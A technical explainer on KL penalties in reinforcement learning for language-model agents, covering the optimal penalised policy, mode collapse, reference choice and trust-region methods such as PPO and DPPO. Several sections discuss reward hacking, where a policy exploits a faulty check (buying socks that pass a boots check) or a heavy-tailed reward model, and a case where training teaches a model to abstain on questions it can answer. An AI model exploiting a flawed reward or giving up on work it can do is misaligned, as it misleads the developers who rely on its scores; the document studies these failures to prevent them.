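# KL constraints in online reinforcement learning for language-model agents, and how strong to make them

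## Why a KL term is added when language-model agents are trained

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm then makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers apply RL to large language models that have already learned to predict text. They first used it to make answers more agreeable to human readers, then to improve mathematics and programming, and now also to train agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In many of these training runs, developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of an earlier model. Developers usually measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and they call the penalty the KL penalty or KL term.

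The weight β sets the strength of the KL term. With a small β, the model can exploit flaws in its score or lose abilities it had before, while a large β may keep it from ever learning the task. The right value depends on what the term is for, but the literature has been vague about this even though the term is popular. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis on the subject, remarks that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood".

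### An agent as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The model's policy is how it assigns probabilities to tokens or actions in a given context. The policy being trained is called the actor. The KL term penalises the actor for moving away from the reference policy, which is often a frozen copy of the same model from before RL began.

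A web agent might be asked to put a pair of waterproof hiking boots, size 42 and under 100 euros, into an online shop's basket. The agent reads a page, writes a few sentences of reasoning, issues an action such as a click or a search query, and receives the next page. After perhaps fifteen turns it stops, and a program returns a reward of 1 if the right boots are in the basket and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward because an automatic check sets it. The alternative is a reward model, a second network that predicts how a person would rate the result. One complete attempt, with its pages, tokens, actions and outcome, is called a trajectory.

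Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast agent training with the older setting, in which an episode consists of a single prompt and one response. An agent makes many decisions in each episode. The state of the world (the stock, the basket, the login session) changes in response to what the agent does, partly at random, and the agent sees only the part of it shown on the current page. Some of the agent's output is plain text that leaves the world unchanged, and some is actions that fetch information or alter something.

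### Learning from the outcome

Most RL for language models relies on policy gradients. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces the idea to a product of two quantities: the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that an action becomes more likely, and a number for how good that action turned out to be. Added up over a trajectory, this gives

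∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected reward, π for the actor, aₜ for the token or action at step t and sₜ for the context in which the actor chose it. E is an average over trajectories that the actor itself produces. Aₜ is the advantage: how much better the action did than the expected result from the same situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, a negative one less likely.

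Training uses the advantage instead of the raw reward because raw rewards give noisy gradient estimates. If the agent already finds the boots nine times in ten, one more success adds little information. Subtracting the expected reward reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. Lambert notes that this noise is worst when rewards are sparse and either 0 or 1.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) estimates the expected result by having the actor attempt the same prompt several times and averaging the rewards. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent tries the boots task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token in a failed one about −0.58. If all eight attempts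 fail, all the advantages are zero and the group's rewards provide no learning signal. The older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), instead trains a separate network to predict the expected result. Both methods also limit how far a single update can move the probabilities, which is different from penalizing the total departure from a reference.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't use a reward. It trains the model on finished outputs, such as recordings of a person buying boots, by raising the probability of each token in them. Developers normally run SFT before RL because RL has nothing to reinforce if the agent never succeeds.

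SFT data are off-policy, meaning they don't come from the current actor. The policy-gradient formula assumes on-policy data, which the current actor has just sampled. But agent trajectories are slow to collect, so engineers often let a slightly outdated copy of the actor generate them while training continues (asynchronous training), or reuse old trajectories from a replay buffer. Either practice makes the data somewhat off-policy.

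### KL divergence and its two directions

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

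Suppose the shopping agent is on a page of search results and can either apply the size filter or type a new search. The reference policy picks each with probability 0.5, and after some training the actor filters with probability 0.9. The reverse KL, KL(actor || reference), is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The forward KL, KL(reference || actor), is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. The gap is modest here but becomes large when the actor's probabilities are more extreme.

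| Reference (filter, search) | Actor (filter, search) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

When the actor almost stops searching, the reverse KL stays below ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) however rare searches become, because it averages over the actor's own actions, which hardly ever include a search. The forward KL has no upper limit in this case. When the actor instead takes up an action that the reference almost never chose, the reverse KL is the one without a limit.

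The penalty in RL is normally the reverse KL, which is convenient because it can be estimated from samples the actor has already generated. It is large when the model starts doing something the reference would almost never do, but small when the model stops doing something the reference did occasionally. Dropping an action to which the reference gave a probability of 1% adds only about 0.01 nats in that context, so the penalty may do little to preserve rarely used skills. Lambert derives that minimising the SFT loss, by contrast, is the same as minimising the forward KL from the training data to the model.

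### The penalised objective

With the penalty in place, training maximises

E[ R(τ) ] − β KL(actor || reference)

where τ is a trajectory sampled from the actor, R(τ) its reward, and β the coefficient. Setting β to zero gives back plain reward maximisation. A larger β is a stronger constraint, and the best policy under it is a version of the reference with its probabilities tilted towards high reward.

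For a single trajectory, the penalty is β times the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Only the agent's own tokens affect that ratio, because the shop responds to a given click in the same way whichever policy made it, so the probabilities of its replies cancel out. With β = 0.1, a successful attempt that the actor was about 7.4 times more likely to produce than the reference has a log-ratio of 2 nats and a net score of 0.8. A successful attempt that both policies were equally likely to produce keeps the full score of 1.

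### Four purposes

People who add the term expect up to four different things from it.

A KL term can help keep the agent's language fluent. The basket check returns 1 whether the agent's reasoning is readable English or a string of repeated words. The reference model gives gibberish a tiny probability, so the reverse KL penalises gibberish heavily. The penalty is also meant to keep outputs varied. *Aligning language models with human preferences* treats penalised RL as a form of Bayesian inference, and argues that the penalty prevents distribution collapse, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few high-scoring outputs.

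The KL term is also meant to limit exploitation of a faulty reward. If the program checks only that the basket holds one item under 100 euros, a pair of socks earns the same reward of 1 as the boots. Lambert uses the term over-optimisation for cases where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The argument is that an actor that stays near the reference should remain in the region where the score is still reliable.

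The KL term may also be added to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on new tasks. For example, an agent trained on shopping tasks could get worse at writing code.

Some developers also add a KL term to make training steadier. Noisy updates can push a policy into a state where its reward collapses and does not recover, and the KL term might prevent this by constantly pulling the policy towards one known to be good.

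These are separate empirical claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, an agent can write flawless English and still have forgotten how to fill in a form. To test fluency, someone has to read the outputs. Detecting exploitation requires comparing the reward with an independent judgment of success. Forgetting needs tests of abilities that the training tasks didn't cover, and stability needs repeated runs with different random seeds.

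### Where the term came from

The technique is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a small network that had learned to continue melodies from 30,000 songs and trained it further with rewards for obeying rules of music theory, using a frozen copy of the original as the reference. They knew the rules described good music incompletely and wanted the rest to come from the data. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63.3% to almost nothing. For comparison, they trained a network on the rules alone. The original network gave that network's notes an average probability of roughly 0.026, about what random choice among the 38 available notes and controls would give. The versions trained with a reference stayed closer to the original, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because the method directly rewards closeness.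 Listeners preferred the melodies from these versions to those from the original network, but the listening test did not include the network trained on the rules alone.

Jaques and colleagues also used a network to generate drug-like molecules. It learned to score well by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or an unrealistically long chain of carbon, so they added explicit penalties to the reward.

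In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the KL penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They added the penalty to encourage variety, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep its text coherent in tasks where people judged only style. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings of disconnected words.

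The same experiments give much weaker evidence that the penalty prevents exploitation. Even with the penalty, the summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences, 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Human labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 84% and 96% of cases respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so a policy that nearly always copied was still close to it in reverse KL. A programming mistake showed even more clearly that the penalty can keep language natural without preventing bad behaviour. The mistake flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty so that the model sought the worst-rated text while staying close to natural language. By the time the team woke up, the model was writing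 fluent, sexually explicit prose whatever the prompt.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the penalty part of a standard recipe. The InstructGPT models were trained in three steps: SFT, reward-model training, and PPO with a per-token KL penalty towards the SFT model. The penalty's stated purpose was to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. The models also got worse at several public language benchmarks, and the team tried to repair this by raising the penalty coefficient β. In this recipe, that was a poor remedy for forgetting: reward dropped significantly, and scores on the reading-comprehension sets DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the updates worked better, and at one setting it reversed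 the declines on both sets with little loss of reward.

### What changes when the model is an agent

All of that work concerned single outputs, mostly short ones. Agents produce far more tokens per attempt, and a trajectory's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Suppose the actor differs from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token. A 50-token reply then differs by 0.5 nats, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.05. A 5,000-token shopping trajectory differs by 50 nats, and the penalty is 5, which is five times the largest reward the agent can earn. A coefficient that gives a chatbot a small penalty can therefore give an agent a penalty larger than its reward, unless the software averages over tokens instead of summing.

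Long trajectories are also harder to train on. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course based on his textbook, Lambert discusses TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. He reports that instabilities grew once trajectories passed ten turns and were absent below five. He attributes them to the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly different policy that generated its data. Penalizing departure from the starting model does not directly address that gap, and several recent agent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL term towards a reference model.

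Sparse rewards also make training harder, because a single reward of 1 after fifteen turns does not show which click mattered. Zhang and colleagues describe this credit assignment problem as largely unsolved. In GRPO, if an agent finds the right boots after a pointless detour, the detour gets the same positive advantage as the decisive search. When every attempt in a group fails, as is common on hard tasks early in training, the reward contributes nothing to the update. Any remaining update comes from the KL term, which pulls the actor back towards a reference policy that could not do the task either.

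A KL term also affects which skills an agent keeps during training. A chatbot's developers can often settle on one set of prompts before training, but an agent's tasks may change along the way. In WebRL, a training method for web agents, harder tasks arrive as the easy ones become routine. By the fifth batch of tasks, the agent has skills it learned in the first four, and a reference model frozen before the first batch lacks them. Staying close to that reference might preserve the model's English, but it doesn't protect the newer skills, and a strong enough penalty could undo some of them.

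## What the coefficient does to the policy that training aims at

For a given reference policy, reward and β, a single policy maximises the penalised objective, and a short formula describes it. Practitioners can use this formula to work out how β affects the optimal policy before training. Training does not always reach that policy, though, and some failures that people blame on the KL term arise during optimisation rather than from the optimal policy itself.

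### The best policy under the penalty

Let y stand for a complete output, such as one answer or one trajectory, and R(y) for its reward. The penalised objective is then

Σ π(y) [ R(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where π_ref is the reference and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Taking −β outside the sum, and writing R(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), gives

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) ] )

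This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets added up to 1. They add up to some other number, Z. Dividing them by Z produces a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The term β log Z is the same for every actor. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the actor equals π*, so π* is the single best policy, provided Z is finite. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this result follows from the objective alone. The result therefore holds for PPO, GRPO or any other method of maximising that objective.

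The derivation assumes that the agent controls the whole output, which is not true if, for example, an online shop changes its stock at random. The formula then applies to each action separately, and the best net score the agent can expect after that action replaces R(y).

### A task the reference solves one time in twenty

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference succeeds in 5% of attempts. The formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so the optimal success rate is

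0.05 exp(1/β) / ( 0.05 exp(1/β) + 0.95 )

| β | Odds of success multiplied by | Optimal success rate | KL(optimum \|\| reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

Almost all of the change happens between β = 1 and β = 0.1. Lower values add next to nothing, because a policy can always succeed with a KL divergence from the reference of only −ln(0.05), or about 3 nats. This policy removes the reference's failures and multiplies the probability of every success by 20, so that the total is 1 again. The divergence is therefore ln 20, which equals −ln(0.05). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this policy the filtered model. He proves that it is the closest always-successful policy to the reference, and that the optimum approaches it as β goes to zero.

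Any fixed β sets a higher target success rate on easy tasks than on hard ones. With β = 0.3, the optimal policy succeeds 97% of the time if the reference succeeds half the time, but under 3% of the time if the reference succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and working out β from it. To reach 90%, β has to be about 0.19 for a task the reference solves 5% of the time and 0.11 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

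Most developers use smaller values than these. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, put typical coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05. At 0.05, the multiplier on the odds is already about 485 million, so the optimum almost always succeeds at anything the reference manages once in a million attempts. In this range, β barely affects how often the optimal policy succeeds. It mainly sets the price of departures that bring no extra reward. The 5,000-token shopping trajectory in the previous section had drifted by 50 nats, and if the reference succeeded 5% of the time, the reward could justify only 3 of them. (All these values assume a KL summed over the trajectory, not averaged over its tokens.)

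### Rare ways of succeeding stay rare

Suppose the reference finds the hiking boots in three ways. It uses the size filter in 4% of attempts, types the size into the search box in 0.9%, and goes through the brand's own page in 0.1%. The filtered model multiplies each of these rates by 20, which gives 80%, 18% and 2%, so the brand page still accounts for one success in fifty, as it did before training.

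GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, build their argument on this kind of comparison. For any two outputs, Z cancels and the formula gives

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β does not affect the ratio. Lowering the coefficient therefore cannot make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

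When two outputs earn different rewards, a small β can turn a slight difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. If the reference gives both outputs the same probability and one earns 0.1 more, then with β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the better one about 10⁴³ times more likely. If a shopping agent got a small bonus for using fewer clicks, its optimal policy would hardly ever take the second-shortest route. When the better output is rarer under the reference, some value of β makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. According to the equation, the two outputs should be equally likely at β = 0.132, and the trained policy did switch from one to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

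The conclusion that correctly optimising the objective produces loss of diversity (mode collapse) is convincing when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy is exactly as varied as the reference policy's own successes.

In their main test on a language model, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally, as long as the format was right. Over a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. This is more collapse than the formula predicts. The optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so training must have failed to reach it in the runs that settled on 2.

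Another common observation supports the same conclusion. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with verifiable rewards raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes to below the original model's level. At the optimum, the chance of success in any number of attempts cannot fall below the original model's, because the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a given prompt by the same factor, which is never less than 1.

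GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the anchor is the good output with the highest probability under the reference model. Every other good output gets a bonus of β times the gap between its reference log-probability and the anchor's. In the boots example with β = 0.1, the brand page would get 0.37 extra and the search box 0.15, and the optimal policy would use all three routes equally often. In many MARA runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model gave both numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

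The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. When the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, the average number of distinct answers in ten attempts was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 after MARA with a reverse KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA with a forward KL penalty reached 4.62. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 good molecules against 6,569 for the standard method, but it found fewer in a variant with a different reward scale, 5,353 against 5,544. None of these tests involved long agent trajectories, where the bonus would tend to favour length because a longer trajectory nearly always has a lower log-probability.

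### Whether reverse KL is to blame

Many papers attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) both describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning it favours one peak of the target distribution over the others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also criticise the field's focus on reverse KL and propose other divergences.

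The idea comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because a bell curve cannot have two peaks. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly has the same optimum under either KL.

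Changing the penalty to forward KL does not solve the problem either. The best policy under a forward KL penalty is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the ratios between correct answers as they were. On the 1-or-2 task, ordinary training with a forward KL penalty also lost diversity. The forward penalty has a further cost, since it discourages the actor from dropping anything the reference did, including its mistakes. In the 5% example with β = 0.1, the optimal success rate under forward KL is 91%, compared with 99.9% under reverse KL.

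Removing the penalty does not restore diversity. With β = 0 and a 0/1 reward, every policy that always succeeds has an expected reward of 1, whether it uses three routes or one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing expected reward, and the KL term only counteracts that pressure. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome.

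The penalty doesn't guarantee diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the probability can be tiny, such as 10⁻⁴³.

Dymetman gives the best argument that reverse KL is partly responsible for collapse. A real model usually cannot represent the filtered model, because that would require predicting which of its attempts the checker will accept. Training therefore has to select among imperfect policies, and at low β a small gain in success outweighs a large loss of variety. His example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy succeeds 93% of the time and spreads its successes much as the reference does. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability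 on a single answer. When β falls below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher. Reverse KL can therefore contribute to collapse when a model cannot match its target, but it isn't the only cause, and a larger β counteracts this effect.

### How training narrows the policy on the way

Ordinary policy-gradient training favours whichever correct answer is already most common. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a small simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs. The most likely correct output appears in more samples, so it gets more updates and becomes even more likely. Eventually it has nearly all the probability, even though all three outputs earn the same reward.

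This happens even without random sampling, though sampling makes it worse. If the boots example has one adjustable parameter for each of the three routes and one for failure, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward with no KL term, each route's parameter grows at a rate proportional to how often the actor uses that route. By the time the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, the three routes' shares of its successes have gone from 80%, 18% and 2% to about 98%, 2% and 0.2%.

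The penalised objective favours restoring the original shares, but only slightly. For an agent that always succeeds, doing so would raise the score by about 0.014 with β = 0.1, and by 0.00014 with β = 0.001. In a real run, noise in the rewards can easily hide an incentive of that size.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Natural gradient descent rescales each update to account for how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Tan and Hong analyse a natural-gradient path on which the policy moves through a series of tilted versions of the reference. The ratios between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers stay constant along this path, so it does not cause the narrowing.

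### When the KL term stops pulling back

Che and colleagues show that the KL term's pull toward the reference policy can fade to almost nothing just when the actor has strayed furthest from it. They studied models that may decline to answer a question, where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and a refusal earns 0. The best rule is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

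Suppose the actor answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is a number that the model computes from the question, and v₀ is the reference's value for the same question. The slope of this curve, σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is close to zero when the actor nearly always answers or nearly always refuses. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to v contains σ′(v) as a factor, and so does the gradient of the penalty:

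d/dv KL(actor || reference) = σ′(v) (v − v₀)

As v falls, the distance v − v₀ grows steadily, but σ′(v) shrinks exponentially, so their product goes to zero.

Che and colleagues call KL(reference || actor) the "reverse KL", but it is the forward KL as defined earlier. The gradient that vanishes in their proof is that of KL(actor || reference), the usual RL penalty. The gradient of the forward KL is σ(v) − σ(v₀), which does not vanish. For a reference that answers 88% of questions, the two gradients compare as follows, before multiplication by β.

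| Actor's answer rate | Pull from KL(actor \|\| reference) | Pull from KL(reference \|\| actor) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.7% | 0.046 | 0.87 |
| 0.005% | 0.0005 | 0.88 |

The reverse KL of refusing everything is also low, at ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats.

The proof works only if refusing is a separate action, answering every question loses points on average, and the questions share parameters through a bounded internal signal. Because of this sharing, pressure to refuse hard questions also lowers v for easy ones. If every question had its own parameter, the actor would settle near the right decision for each, and would get closer as β shrank. The shared parameters therefore lead training away from a sound optimum. The training curve still looks like progress, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero.

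A test of this on Qwen2.5-1.5B used three random seeds and a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL term, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by the tenth update, but it recovered after more than 6,000 updates.

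In the experiment, the model chose whether to refuse with its first token, and the question mixture was built to meet the conditions, so the result does not show how common the problem is. But agents often have a similar choice. If a shopping agent is penalized more for a wrong purchase than for giving up, and most of its early purchases are wrong, it could learn to give up on tasks it can do. Raising β would be an unreliable defence, because β multiplies a pull toward the reference model that has almost vanished. Che and colleagues instead made the model answer every question and report its confidence, and applied the threshold only after training. This raised accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs from 43% to 69%.

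### When a small KL does not contain a faulty reward

The formula for the optimum treats an exploit like a real success. Suppose the reference succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts at the boots task, and in another 1% it buys socks that the faulty check accepts. At low β, the optimal policy earns the full reward every time, but 91% of its purchases are socks. Its KL from the reference is only 4.5 nats.

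A small enough KL limits the damage when the true outcome has a limited range. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between two policies by at most √(KL/2). With a KL of 0.02 nats, the true success rate can therefore change by at most 0.1. At 3 nats, the amount needed to master the 5% task, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the change.

Even a tiny KL from the reference policy does not limit the average reward if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as the true value plus an error and considers how likely very large errors are. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any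 KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof takes outputs whose reward exceeds t and raises their combined probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain. The average reward then goes up by at least about c, and the KL is roughly

(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) )

Suppose the distribution is heavy-tailed, with probability 1/t³ of exceeding t, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces the extreme outputs 1% of the time at a KL of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 attempts at a KL of about 0.0003 nats, with the same average gain. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the KL would be about 10 nats in both cases.

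The formula for π* also breaks down in this case. Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum however large the coefficient is.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely end somewhere else, with both the reward and the KL growing. The version for language models assumes that the environment responds predictably and that the reward depends only on the final text, which excludes a shop whose stock changes randomly. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, the low-KL policies are about as good as the reference, so the harm is that the measured reward rises sharply without any real improvement. The theorem does not apply to a 0/1 check, because a bounded reward rules out the effect.

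Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. They also ran an automated search for text that the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. A policy that output the best text found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value keeps rising as the penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and some technical conditions hold. They doubt that independence holds in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre outputs have large errors. Selecting for very high reward then favours mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive. They think this kind of dependence explains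 why earlier experiments found over-optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

Developers can cap the reward, but this has a drawback when the real stakes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are capped, the agent has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one. The theorem also applies to losses. If they are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy with a KL divergence from it close to zero can still have an arbitrarily large average loss.

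## Choosing the policy to stay close to

A KL penalty favours whatever the reference policy does, good or bad, so the choice of reference determines what the penalty can preserve. Developers mostly choose among five references: the initial model, the policy at the end of the previous training phase, the best checkpoint so far, a periodically updated copy of the actor, and a moving average of the actor's weights.

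### References that stay fixed

The usual choice is the initial model, meaning the model just before RL. It writes fluent text and still has the abilities that RL might damage. It also suits training with a reward model, because the reward model is typically trained on the reference model's outputs, as Ma, Pu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026).

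A KL penalty for moving away from the initial model also penalizes useful changes. Suppose the initial model opened a shop's size chart 1% of the time and the trained agent nearly always opens it. That habit adds about 4.6 nats to the KL divergence each time the choice comes up, and the total grows as the agent learns more such habits.

WebRL uses the policy from the end of the previous phase as the reference, which also protects what the agent has learned since RL began. But this preserves that phase's mistakes too, and lets the agent drift a little further from the initial model in every phase.

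The penalty's effect also depends on the contexts in which the trainer computes it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much performance an agent can lose on an earlier task, and the limit depends on the KL divergence from the old policy in that task's contexts. The paper concludes that a penalty computed only on new tasks can prevent forgetting only if the new data resemble the old. If a shopping agent is next trained to book flights, a penalty averaged over booking pages hardly constrains what it does on shopping pages. Constraining it there requires keeping the old shopping prompts and running the old policy on them.

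A third fixed option is the best checkpoint so far. In tests of *ARMOR* (2026), a method for stabilising RL, training improved whether it started from a run's peak checkpoint or from a later, degraded one, but starting from the peak led to a higher final score. Both runs reset the reference every 160 steps, so neither tested a fixed reference. Keeping the best checkpoint as the reference protects the agent's peak performance, but only as measured on the validation tasks. If a checkpoint scored highest because it exploited a faulty check, the penalty will discourage the agent from moving away from that behaviour.

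### Limits on a single update

PPO and GRPO also compare the actor with the policy that generated the current batch of data to limit the size of an update. That policy is usually only a few updates old. They limit updates because the data become misleading once the actor behaves differently from the policy that produced them.

The idea goes back to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, review the reasoning. Let μ be the policy that generated the data and π the updated actor. The data then give an estimate of how much better π is than μ:

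E[ ( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ) A(s, a) ]

The ratio reweights each recorded action by how much more likely the actor is to take it now than when the data was collected. The actor will also reach different pages, which the data may not cover, and the ratio does not correct for this. The resulting error is small while the current policy is close to the one that collected the data, so TRPO maximises the estimate subject to a cap on the divergence between the two. The policies that satisfy the cap make up the trust region.

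TRPO needs information about the curvature of the objective, which takes a lot of computation for large models. PPO, introduced in 2017, uses a rule called clipping that is simpler to compute because it depends only on the ratio for the token the agent produced. With a typical range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative.

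Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio is a poor guide when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely. The table compares two of their examples, with all other tokens grouped as one alternative.

| Token's probability | Ratio | Outside 0.8–1.2? | Probability moved | KL(new \|\| old), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 | 0.43 |

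Clipping blocks the smaller change in the table but permits the larger one. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces clipping with a rule that blocks a token's update if it would push the token's probability further from its value under μ and the two policies already differ by more than a threshold δ in that context. Comparing the policies over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With δ = 0.15, DPPO permits the first change in the table and blocks any further move in the direction of the second. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the threshold is still the same at every position in the text.

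Qi and colleagues tested DPPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,460 mathematics problems that the model was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy in training. DPPO came close, while methods with no limit on policy change eventually collapsed, despite very low learning rates. The software that generates text and the software that computes gradients give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. A version of DPPO that measured change from the gradient software's probabilities, instead of those that had produced the data, also collapsed.

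A very small share of updates caused the collapses. Training became stable when the team blocked only updates on failed attempts that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates.

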